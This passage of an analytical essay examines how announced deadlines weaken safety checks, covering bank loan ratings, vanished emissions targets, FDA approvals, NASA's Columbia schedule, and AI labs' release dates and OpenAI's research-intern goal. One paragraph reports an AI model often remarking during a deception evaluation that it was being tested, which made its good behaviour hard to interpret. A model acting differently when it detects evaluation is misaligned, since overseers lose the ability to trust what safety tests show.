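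These figures give a rough rule for when an officer is better off confessing. If exposure would hurt her twice as much as confessing, she should confess once she thinks the chance of exposure is above one half. If it would hurt four times as much, she should confess once she thinks the chance is above one quarter. Early in the relationship, the chance is presumably well below both thresholds, and the borrower may recover before anyone looks.

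Hertzberg and colleagues also found that an approaching handover did not affect the ratings given by the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably more settled. That supports the career explanation too. The pattern was stronger among officers who had originated more lending, which fits either explanation because those officers had more to justify and more to lose.

Outside raters can face the same pressure. Some companies have loans whose interest rate rises if a credit rating agency downgrades the company. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies are slower and less likely to downgrade these companies when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs, especially when the company is one of the agency's most profitable clients. The agency risks annoying a customer, even though it doesn't pay the extra interest itself. Hertzberg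 and colleagues mention similar behaviour among police who recorded offences as less serious than they were, and teachers who cheated on their students' standardised tests.

In all these cases, people are under pressure not to make a finding that would have burdensome consequences. They can avoid making it without openly breaking the rule, by postponing the assessment, choosing a less strict method or judging a doubtful case leniently. Each of these choices may look reasonable to a colleague.

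Tarn's framework creates the same pressure. If Tarn finds that its model helps undergraduates plan a pathogen at least twice as often as a search engine does, it will delay the launch by about three months. Someone at Tarn has to choose which undergraduates to recruit, how long they get and whether a plan with one serious error counts as a success. A slightly stricter marking scheme could lower a result from 2.1 times to 1.9. The pressure is probably strongest in such close cases, and Anthropic's staff have described something similar around their own company's policy.

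This creates a problem for setting limits in advance. A limit needs a serious consequence, or managers will ignore it, but a more serious consequence also gives people more reason to avoid finding that they have reached the limit. The Argentine bank reduced the problem by making a second look likely and by making it worse to conceal a problem than to admit it. Judging by the computer ratings, fixing the test method beforehand could also help, although a formula can't replace judgement about everything that matters.

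### Promises that disappear

In the examples so far, people were reluctant to deliver bad news because doing so would hurt them. But companies can also drop a public promise with almost no consequences, at least when the promise concerns carbon emissions. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined what happened to corporate targets due in 2020. The study covered 1,041 firms in CDP, the largest collection of companies' own climate disclosures, with targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either their direct emissions or the emissions from the energy they bought.

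Jiang and colleagues counted a target as met if the firm reported full progress or described the target as achieved. They counted it as failed if the firm was still reporting on it at the end and had fallen short, and as disappeared if the firm stopped reporting on it before the end without having met it.

| Outcome of the 2020 target | Firms | Share | Firms with a press release on the outcome | Firms with media coverage of the outcome |
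|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Almost four times as many targets disappeared as openly failed. For example, when 2020 came, the airline Finnair didn't mention its 2020 target in its financial statements and had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

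A target's disappearance doesn't always mean the firm was failing to meet it. Some of these firms may have replaced their 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year, and as a group their emissions cuts didn't differ significantly from those of firms that met their targets. But among the disappeared targets whose result Jiang and colleagues could work out from reported emissions, 63% would have been missed. Only 15% of the firms stopped reporting in 2020 itself, so the pandemic doesn't explain why they stopped.

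Firms that failed weren't much more forthcoming. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88, but only 26 of them acknowledged the failure. Sixteen used a plain word such as "missed" or "failed".

Share prices and trading volumes didn't change significantly when the results came out, and firms that missed their targets didn't face significantly more environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Environmental ratings and the tone of media coverage didn't significantly worsen overall, except that the ratings firm MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets. Jiang and colleagues checked whether people had already reacted to earlier progress reports, or were forgiving firms for the pandemic or for aiming high, but none of these explained the weak reaction.

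Firms did benefit from announcing their targets, however. Their environmental scores and media sentiment improved afterward, although their share prices didn't move. The press covered 89 firms' announcements but only 51 firms' results. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and then let it lapse with almost no penalty.

The study has some weaknesses. Companies reported their own progress, so they may have overstated some of the 633 successes. The sample leaves out firms that stopped answering CDP's survey. It also includes only 88 failures, so the study is better evidence against a large market penalty than against a small one.

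### When does publicity bind?

The three firms that missed their targets and did get press coverage, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted the failure in their own reports. News articles about FedEx and Kraft Heinz put the missed target in the headline, and over roughly the next two weeks their shares did about 4% and 6% worse than expected. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to establish an average effect, and other news may have moved their shares. But if the pattern is real, investors punish companies that admit missing a target but not those that stay silent.

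At the Argentine bank, staying silent was the riskier choice once a successor was due to read the file. A company with an emissions target usually had nobody who would come back in 2020 and ask about it. This difference probably matters more than how publicly the promise was made. Publicity makes a promise hard to drop when somebody will check it at a known time, will notice if no result is reported, and can penalize whoever made it.

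Comparisons between countries and industries partly support this. Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press, and firms that attracted more coverage of their emissions met their targets more often. However, targets disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may find it less harmful to let a target disappear than to miss it, much as bank staff preferred to avoid a bad rating. They also say that firms in other countries may just have reported their successes less accurately. Countries differ in too many other ways for these comparisons to settle the matter.

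Frontier labs are few and attract far more attention than most of the companies in the emissions study, so an abandoned promise is more likely to be noticed. A lab that deleted its whole safety framework would quickly make the news. But a change to a single paragraph could still go unnoticed, and Zhu found that labs' own accounts often leave out changes that weaken their policies.

A company can therefore find one of its public promises harder to drop than another. If Tarn's model isn't on sale on 1 June, customers will know that day, and rivals will have reason to point it out. If the outside experts get five hours with the filters instead of 100, almost nobody outside Tarn will know unless the company says so or someone leaks it. Publicity may then push the managers to keep the launch date at the expense of the safety rule, even though they announced both.

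## What happens to safety when a date is fixed in advance?

Other organisations before Tarn have had a public date and an unfinished safety check at the same time. US drug regulators work to review deadlines, and NASA planned years of space shuttle flights around a single launch date. Outsiders have studied what happened to safety in both cases.

### Drug reviews and the calendar

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the evidence and approved the drug. Review deadlines followed a 1992 law. By 2008, the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). No law required it to meet the deadline, but the average review time still fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months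 in 2001.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared the timing of drug approvals with the drugs' later safety records. They found that approvals bunched up just before review deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems once on the market. The comparison included drugs whose reviewers had taken more time.

The bunching is not very surprising, since most people finish work around when it is due. The safety difference is more worrying, but reviewers don't assign drugs to approval dates at random. A drug with excellent evidence might get through early, while a doubtful one takes all the available time. Drugs approved in the last few weeks before the deadline would then have more problems even if nobody had rushed.

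Drugs whose reviews ran past the deadline had fewer safety problems than drugs the FDA approved just in time. This makes rushing a more plausible explanation, because if the only factor were that doubtful drugs take longer to review, the late ones should have had the most problems. The evidence isn't conclusive, since some reviews may have overrun for reasons unrelated to the drug's safety, such as missing paperwork.

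The FDA criticised the study, and Carpenter's team later published corrected estimates. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a more recent survey of the research, still reports the association but calls it a potential link between deadlines and decision quality, which seems about right for an observational study.

If the link is real, a shortage of time could be enough to produce worse decisions, without escalation of commitment. FDA reviewers hadn't invented the drugs, invested in them or promised patients that they would work, so they had little of their own to justify.

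The deadlines may also have been worthwhile, since patients who need an effective drug benefit from getting it 14 months sooner. A fair assessment would weigh that benefit against the extra safety problems. The 90% target also let reviewers go past the deadline on one application in ten and still keep the agency's promise. A company that has announced a single launch date has no such allowance for its hardest case.

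### NASA's line in the sand

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. NASA employees repeatedly told investigators about a date more than a year after the accident, 19 February 2004.

In 2001, planners set a date for NASA to launch Node 2, a section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. By all accounts the date was realistic at the time, and managers assumed they could get a postponement if circumstances justified one. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA risked losing White House and congressional support for expanding it if the agency missed the date.

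Flights then fell behind schedule, but NASA kept the date. By late summer 2002, it needed to prepare and launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver with a clock counting down to 19 February. Every month, the shuttle and station managers briefed the head of NASA on how many spare days remained, which typically took up more than half of their slides.

Staff found extra days by reducing tests, doing more tasks at once and planning to work through the holidays. They also skipped or deferred some tests they had previously called requirements. Even so, in December 2002 the managers' own briefing put the most likely launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004, while the official target remained 19 February.

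Keeping a target after concluding that you will probably miss it looks a lot like escalation. It can also be ordinary management, since a tight target may get a project finished in March that would otherwise slip to June. Which one it is depends on what people give up to meet the target. The most important example at NASA concerned foam.

In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last launch, the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam about 12 inches long from the same part of the tank as Columbia later did. NASA had classified every earlier loss it knew of from this spot as an in-flight anomaly, which meant staff had to fix the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. The specialists who analysed launch photographs recommended the same classification, but managers assigned an "action" instead, which only required a team to find the cause and propose a remedy. They set the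 due date after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

NASA managers cut corners by reclassifying a problem. NASA still had a rule that it must resolve anomalies before flying again, but managers avoided having to do so by not calling the foam loss an anomaly. In much the same way, loan officers left their bank's monitoring rule intact but were reluctant to rate a borrower as risky.

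At the review before the next flight, the main argument for launching was that foam had never caused a disaster. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that the tank wouldn't lose foam from that area again, although nobody had changed anything since the last loss. The calculation left out three earlier losses. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later went through the photographs and concluded that such losses had occurred on about 10% of flights. Linda Ham, a manager, attended the review and didn't challenge the argument for launching, but she called it "lousy" in an email while Columbia was in orbit.

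The Board concluded that the commitment to 19 February had influenced many decisions before Columbia's flight, but it expressed varying certainty about the date's effect on decisions about the foam. Its strongest statement was that the goal of finishing Node 2 on time had encouraged managers to keep flying after the Atlantis foam loss. Elsewhere it wrote that the schedule "appears to have influenced" that decision, or only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. It did not establish that anyone had chosen the milder label to protect the schedule.

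Habit is a serious rival explanation. Foam and other debris had hit the shuttles for two decades without destroying one. In 1992, NASA launched a mission before resolving a foam anomaly from the previous flight. After a worse case in 1997, it flew nine more missions while testing remedies. NASA was not working toward the Node 2 deadline in those years. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance of things that aren't supposed to happen the "normalization of deviance".

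Managers also had a more immediate reason to keep flying. The next mission was due to bring home a space station crew, and a delay beyond early December would have kept them in orbit past an agreed 180-day limit. Either the crew's return or the Node 2 date could explain, more easily than habit, why managers dropped the anomaly label in October 2002 after using it for so long, but the two pressures are hard to separate.

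The evidence is stronger for what happened after Columbia reached orbit. The Board found that most of Ham's questions about the foam strike concerned the next launch rather than what to do for the crew already in space.

Members of NASA's upper management told investigators that there had been no undue pressure to hold the date. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Admiral Gehman as saying that every manager denied schedule pressure while every ordinary worker described a lot of it. The Board sided with the workers, but the managers may well have been sincere. A manager who praises people for each spare day they find doesn't have to order them to cut a test, and nobody wants to be the one who says the date is impossible. Asking executives is therefore a poor way to find out whether a deadline affected safety.

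### What executives would give up for a target

Executives can be much franker about financial targets. Public companies report their earnings every quarter, and investors compare them with the consensus, the average of stock analysts' forecasts. Many companies guide analysts towards a particular number, which makes the forecast close to a public promise.

In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, and interviewed 20. They asked what each executive's company might do if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said their company would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance. About 55% said it would delay a new project, even at a small cost in value. Only 8% said it would change its accounting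 assumptions.

One executive explained in an interview that auditors can question a company's accounts but can't readily challenge ordinary business decisions. The executives were therefore most willing to make cuts that outside auditors were least likely to object to. They may also have been less willing to admit to accounting tricks because the survey followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

The researchers then described a project that would earn 16% a year at a company whose capital cost 12%. It was clearly worth doing, but it would reduce that quarter's earnings by ten cents a share. The consensus forecast was $1.90 a share.

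| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average stated chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row. The stated chance of going ahead falls by 21 percentage points when the project would push the company below the forecast, and by only a few points after that. It doesn't recover in the last row, where the company will miss the forecast badly whatever it does, even though an executive who cared only about meeting the forecast would no longer have a reason to reject the project. Some executives probably dislike reporting lower earnings in general.

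Companies that gave analysts a lot of guidance were less willing to miss the forecast for the sake of the project (56%) than those that gave little (64%). This fits the idea that announcing a number makes it harder to abandon. But companies choose whether to give guidance, and those that care most about forecasts may be the ones that give it.

The executives were answering hypothetical questions, and only about 10% of those the researchers approached took part. The study's best-known finding is that 78% of executives would sacrifice long-term value to keep earnings smooth, which isn't quite the same as hitting a target. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, went further, arguing that companies destroy more value by chasing earnings targets than recent high-profile frauds had destroyed. Executives' accounts of what they might do are weak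 evidence for a total that large.

Graham and colleagues point out that sacrificing some value may be the executives' best choice if the market reacts harshly to a missed target. The executives said that investors treat even a small miss as a sign of hidden trouble, because investors assume that any healthy company can find an extra cent or two. About 77% agreed that meeting targets helped their management team's reputation, while only 40% agreed that it helped employees earn bonuses.

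Targets can also affect people who have no investors to please. In *Goal setting as a motivator of unethical behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked people to solve anagrams. They gave some participants specific goals and told others to do their best. People who missed their goals were more likely to overstate how much they had done. This happened even when reaching the goal earned no money, so financial incentives can't be the whole explanation. The effect was particularly strong among people who had only just fallen short.

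Solving anagrams is very different from product safety work, and these goals were amounts of work, not dates. Knowledge at Wharton's article about the research compares the behaviour to manufacturers shipping unfinished products to meet sales targets. The strong effect near the goal is probably the most useful finding for cases like Tarn's. A team that needs 100 hours of testing would be much more tempted to round up after 95 hours than after five.

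Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (Ordóñez et al., 2009) answers criticism from Locke and Latham by comparing goals to a strong medicine, which can help but needs careful prescription and monitoring. Both sides can accept that goals can improve performance. A deadline may lead people to do useful work and also to misreport whether they have finished it.

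### When is it rational to ship on time?

Some of the people in these cases may have been biased, but a company can also put a date ahead of safety after calculating correctly. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that launching on 1 June is worth $100 million to Tarn and carries a 4% chance of a serious failure. Repairing its filters first and launching in September is worth $90 million and carries a 1% chance. A serious failure would cost $500 million.

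The expected value of each choice is the value of the launch minus the chance of failure times the cost of a failure. Launching in June has an expected value of 100 − 0.04 × 500, or $80 million. Launching in September has an expected value of 90 − 0.01 × 500, or $85 million. Tarn should wait, because the delay lowers the value of the launch by $10 million but cuts the expected cost of failure by $15 million.

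Money that Tarn has already spent doesn't affect which date is better. If developing the model cost $300 million, we subtract that from both results and get −$220 million for June and −$215 million for September, so waiting is still better by $5 million.

Suppose that missing the announced date would damage Tarn's reputation and cost it $8 million in lost business. September's value falls to $77 million, and June becomes the better choice. The loss matters much less to the public than to Tarn, since the business may go to a rival.

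Tarn might also not have to pay for all the harm it causes. If it pays for only a fifth, a failure costs it $100 million, and victims and the wider public bear the other $400 million. Even if a delay does no damage to Tarn's reputation, June is now worth $96 million to the company (100 − 0.04 × 100) and September $89 million (90 − 0.01 × 100).

| Case (illustrative, $ million) | June | September | Better for Tarn |
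|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn bears all the harm | 80 | 85 | September |
| The same, after subtracting $300 million already spent | −220 | −215 | September |
| Missing the date also costs $8 million | 80 | 77 | June |
| Tarn bears a fifth of the harm, with no cost for missing the date | 96 | 89 | June |

Waiting reduces the chance of failure by three percentage points, so it pays for itself only if a failure would cost Tarn more than about $333 million. If we leave reputation aside, Tarn will launch in June whenever it bears less than two-thirds of the harm, even if none of its managers are proud, careless or attached to past spending.

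Breaking the safety rule could also damage Tarn's reputation, but only if people find out. Suppose this damage would cost $8 million, the same as missing the date, and that Tarn again bears all the harm. If outsiders are certain to discover the breach, June is worth $72 million and September $77 million, so Tarn should wait. If the chance of discovery is only one in four, June is worth $78 million, slightly more than September. Waiting is worth more only if the chance of discovery exceeds three in eight.

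Bias could still affect the decision through the estimate of risk. In the original example, which leaves out reputation, June becomes the better choice if Tarn's managers estimate the chance of failure at below 3% rather than 4%. The students in Arkes and Blumer's study were more optimistic about the radar plane when they read that the company had already invested in it. Managers who have announced a date might similarly lower their estimate from 4% to 2.5%, and their calculation would look reasonable to anyone who accepted that figure.

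Outsiders can't tell from an on-time launch alone whether a company has escalated its commitment, even if the product later fails. It would be stronger evidence if the company had lowered its estimate of the risk after the announcement without any new tests to justify it.

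## What gives way when an AI lab announces a release date?

When an AI lab can't finish everything by its chosen date, it can move the date, ship less of the product, test less, or declare success by an easier standard. Labs have done all four since 2024.

| Product or goal | Date the lab had in mind | What happened | What gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024, set internally | Launched on 13 May 2024 | Testing time |
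| ChatGPT's new voice mode | Within weeks of 13 May 2024 | Small trial from 30 July, wide release in late September | Date |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | June 2025 | Released on 5 August 2025 | Date |
| ChatGPT's adult mode | December 2025 | Postponed to early 2026, then shelved that March | Date, then the product |
| Behemoth (Meta) | Spring 2025, set internally | Postponed, and still unreleased at the end of 2025 | Date, then apparently the product |
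| Grok 5 (xAI) | End of 2025 | Moved to the first quarter of 2026 | Date |
| Automated research intern (OpenAI) | September 2026 | OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had succeeded | Arguably the standard for success |

### Dates that held

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, its main ChatGPT model at the time, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the date and that safety staff had squeezed their tests into about a week. Windows Central reported that the company sent invitations to the launch party before the tests, and that an employee said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

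The party invitations are the most informative detail, because people don't usually plan a party for a launch they think a test might stop. They suggest that managers had already decided to launch and expected the tests to confirm that decision. They don't show that GPT-4o was dangerous, since a hurried test can still give the right answer. Google's conference is also enough to explain the hurry, without any attachment to past spending.

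In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that short testing periods had become common at OpenAI. The company had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this reckless, and some researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons.

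Two complaints were about the model versions that testers examined. Some testers worked on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. The Decoder reported that a former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The other complaint was about fine-tuning, or training a model further on specialised material, which can reveal what a determined misuser could get out of it. In the safety report for its o3-mini model, OpenAI said that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biology task after fine-tuning, but it gave no such result for newer models.

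Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had saved time. This is a reasonable answer for some kinds of testing, since a computer can put 10,000 questions to a model overnight. A lab releasing a slightly improved model also doesn't need to repeat every test it ran on the last one. GPT-4 was a much bigger step than many later releases, so its six months of testing is a high standard to hold them to.

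Automation helps much less when the test involves people. Tarn's biology test needs undergraduates with time to work and experts to mark their plans, and its filter test takes outsiders 100 hours. Some problems also take a while to find. The Financial Times quoted a GPT-4 tester as saying that some dangerous capabilities did not surface until two months into the work. A few days might be enough to check a model for known problems but far too short to find new ones.

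These reports rely heavily on anonymous staff, who may be unusually unhappy. But outside evaluators have described similar limits on their testing under their own names. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model before its April 2025 release, wrote that it did so "in a relatively short time" and with simple supporting software, and that more effort would probably have gotten better performance from the model.

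On 24 January 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo found nothing egregious, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Apollo thought it would need substantial new experiments to learn much more, and declined to give a formal assessment. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed all this in the system card, but it still released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access.

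Evaluators depend on labs for early access, so they have some reason to phrase their complaints gently. Credit rating agencies face similar pressure with their most profitable clients. If an evaluator says that time was short, we can probably believe it, but we can't conclude from an evaluator's silence that it had enough time.

### Dates that moved

OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode for ChatGPT at the GPT-4o launch and said paying users would start to get it within weeks. In late June 2024 it announced a one-month delay to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content and to add the computing capacity needed to serve millions of people at once. A small trial began on 30 July, but most subscribers waited until late September.

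Later evidence fits the safety reason fairly well. In the GPT-4o system card, published that August, OpenAI described rare cases in which the model had started imitating the user's voice. The company had added a filter to cut off any voice it hadn't approved. The card doesn't show how much of the delay was due to safety and how much to a shortage of computers. The launch does show that a lab can keep a release date by splitting the product, since GPT-4o's text features came out on the day and the voice features, which needed more work, came later.

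OpenAI twice delayed the open-weight model it had promised, whose weights anyone would be able to download. People expected it in June 2025, but that month chief executive Sam Altman said it would come later in the summer because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". Outsiders couldn't check that reason. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that OpenAI couldn't take the weights back once they were out.

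OpenAI released the model on 5 August with a paper describing a test relevant to this worry. Its researchers had fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that it still fell short of the company's "High" capability threshold. The paper is much better evidence that the delay was for safety than a press statement would be, but it doesn't show when the work began or what prompted the extra weeks.

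Competition may also explain the second delay. On the day OpenAI announced it, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, and OpenAI may not have wanted its own model to look worse by comparison. The delay lasted 25 days, which is too short to train a new large model but long enough to improve an existing one. Safety and competition could both have motivated the delay, since a lab gives up less by delaying for safety when its product isn't yet impressive.

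Even a company that thinks only about its own costs has reason to treat this launch differently from GPT-4o's. OpenAI runs GPT-4o on its own computers, so it can fix a fault after launch or withdraw the model. It can't fix or withdraw copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. In the earlier calculation for Tarn, an irreversible mistake raises the cost of failure, so waiting becomes the better choice at a lower probability of failure.

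Altman announced the adult mode in a post on 14 October 2025, saying that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. Two weeks later, in a livestream about OpenAI's plans (OpenAI, 2025), he said he wished he had used a different example but defended the idea of treating adult users like adults. In December, another executive, Fidji Simo, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 because the company wanted to get better at estimating users' ages. In March, OpenAI postponed it again to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely.

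OpenAI gave two reasons for delaying the product. The Wall Street Journal reported that the age system had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, which supports the reason OpenAI gave in December. The other reason, that OpenAI had higher priorities, is harder to verify because any company can say this. Still, OpenAI dropped a plan that its chief executive had personally announced, the opposite of what Staw's theory of self-justification would predict.

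Meta previewed Behemoth, a very large model, in April 2025 without giving a public release date. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed its internal release target from spring to autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a release. This explanation came from leaks and is embarrassing to Meta, so there is less reason to suspect that the company invented it.

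xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had predicted that Grok 5 would be released before the end of 2025. In November he moved the release to the first quarter of 2026 and said the model would have six trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A delay combined with an enormous product is a familiar pattern in late engineering projects, but we can't tell from it whether xAI had received bad news about the model.

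### The automated research intern

In OpenAI's October 2025 livestream, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki also said the company was planning for AI research interns by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong, and Altman said that OpenAI had "set goals and missed them miserably before". On X the same day, Altman wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models.

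The goal was set for an exact month but barely defined. OpenAI did not say how often the intern had to succeed, how much help it could have, or who would judge it. OpenAI's descriptions of the goal became more specific over the next 11 months.

| Date | Description of the intern |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" |
| March 2026 | A system that takes on a small number of specific research problems by itself, including tasks that would take a person a few days |
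| September 2026 | A system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days |

The March version comes from *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026), which was based partly on an interview with Pachocki. The phrase "by itself" is Heaven's, so it may not reflect exactly what OpenAI meant. The part about a few days is a direct quotation from Pachocki, and it still appeared in September.

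On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, defined it, measured its own performance and published the result. The article also noted that the definition is limited to well-defined tasks with a human steering.

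OpenAI's September definition is easier to meet than the March one, because working under human direction is easier than working alone. Whether it is also easier to meet than the October one is less clear. Human interns also get well-defined tasks and a supervisor, so the September definition is a fair reading of the word "intern". OpenAI mostly left its standard open until the results were in, rather than lowering it. This is a problem because a company that sets its standard after seeing its results can choose one it has already met.

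#### Did OpenAI meet its own definition?

The most useful evidence in OpenAI's announcement is the success rate of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) on tasks researchers gave them, which generally rose between January and July 2026. But over six months, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

So even if the agents had succeeded at every four-to-eight-hour task, they would have finished fewer than half of them without help. The true share must be lower because some tasks failed. Tasks that take a person several days are presumably harder, and OpenAI gave no overall success rate for them in its written account.

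An intervention might be anything from a rescue to a quick clarification, so a task that needed one isn't necessarily a failure. The six-month figure also mixes older and newer agents, so it may understate what the best agents could do by September. But OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. If agents fail more often in those cases, the success rates are too high.

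Figures from November support the same conclusion. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). OpenAI said at the time that humans were still central to AI development. An intern who needs help with most half-day jobs can still be very useful, but is far from being able to work on a problem alone for several days.

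However, the September definition only requires a system that *can* do tasks of a few days, with no minimum number, so a handful of successes would be enough. OpenAI very probably had those, and so met the goal as it defined it in September. Its published evidence didn't show that it had met the more independent version that Heaven described in March.

Much of the remaining evidence is about how heavily researchers used the agents. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top 10% of users each used more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this doesn't mean OpenAI got 3.1 times as much science. A researcher who runs four agents on the same problem and discards three of the answers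 increases agent hours without necessarily increasing output.

OpenAI originally promised that the interns would meaningfully accelerate researchers, so it most needed to measure speed. It reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But its computing power had also grown a lot, and that alone would allow more experiments. OpenAI relied on an impression shared by many of its staff to judge the overall effect on progress.

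Researchers at OpenAI were posting fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team had stopped holding office hours. OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had picked up the questions. This evidence is more persuasive because nobody had a target for the number of requests, so there was little reason to manipulate it. The decline suggests that agents were doing work that colleagues used to do, but it is weaker evidence about whether agents could do original research.

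The comparison to an "intern" can also be tested. In July, senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would pick the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. He works for OpenAI, so his opinion is limited evidence. A blind comparison, in which judges marked work by agents and human interns without knowing which was which, would be much better evidence.

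Fortune (2026) called the September post an unusually detailed picture of automation inside a leading lab. That seems right, and OpenAI provided some of the best evidence against a generous reading of its own claim. The company also kept to its date despite pausing some training that summer after a security incident.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to declare success. In the livestream where it announced the original goal, Altman said the company had taken on about $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments and would need much more if the research went as hoped. News that the first research milestone had slipped might have worried the people paying for this. Even a manager with no emotional attachment to the goal would have seen that risk.

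#### The goal for 2028

The later milestone has changed while its date is still some way off. In October 2025, Pachocki spoke of a fully automated AI researcher that could deliver larger projects autonomously. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems "may" do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". They added that entirely automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

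The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted this as OpenAI backing away from full automation, and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. That is plausible, but the June post still listed building an automated AI researcher as a main goal. In September, OpenAI again said it was making strong progress towards building one by March 2028, which would work under human supervision. OpenAI has kept the same name for the goal while varying how much autonomy it implies.

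Changing the definition well before the deadline is better than changing it afterwards, because the company can't yet know which version it will meet. But in their June post, Altman and Pachocki didn't mention that they were replacing an earlier description that had promised more. For people to judge the result in 2028, OpenAI would need to say beforehand what share of the research counts as significant and how much supervision is allowed.

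### Has any lab escalated?

Full escalation requires decision-makers to learn that a plan is failing and then commit more to it. None of these cases clearly fits that description.

Managers pressed on with GPT-4o despite complaints from their own staff, which may make it look like the best candidate for escalation of commitment. But the complaints were about the process, and there is no good evidence that managers launched the model after tests had shown it to be unsafe. They had cut the time available to find out whether it was. This resembles the bank whose loan officers avoided giving risky ratings more than it resembles Staw's students, who had seen the bad accounts and still put in more money.

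Spending on the research intern rose steeply. By November, according to Udinmwen, top researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. But success rates also rose for much of the year, and spending more on something that is improving isn't escalation of commitment. It would be escalation if success rates had stalled for six months while the company doubled its budget and repeated the date.

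Meta comes closest to escalation of commitment. After its Behemoth model disappointed the company's engineers, Meta spent even more on AI. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. But the New York Times reported in July that the new team had discussed abandoning Behemoth. Meta apparently became less committed to the failing model even as it committed more to building a leading one.

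That fits the study of California banks, in which new executives were quicker to write off their predecessors' bad loans. It also fits a simpler explanation, that Meta was behind its rivals, had plenty of money and needed a better model. Neither explanation depends on anyone trying to recover sunk costs.

### The delays nobody hears about

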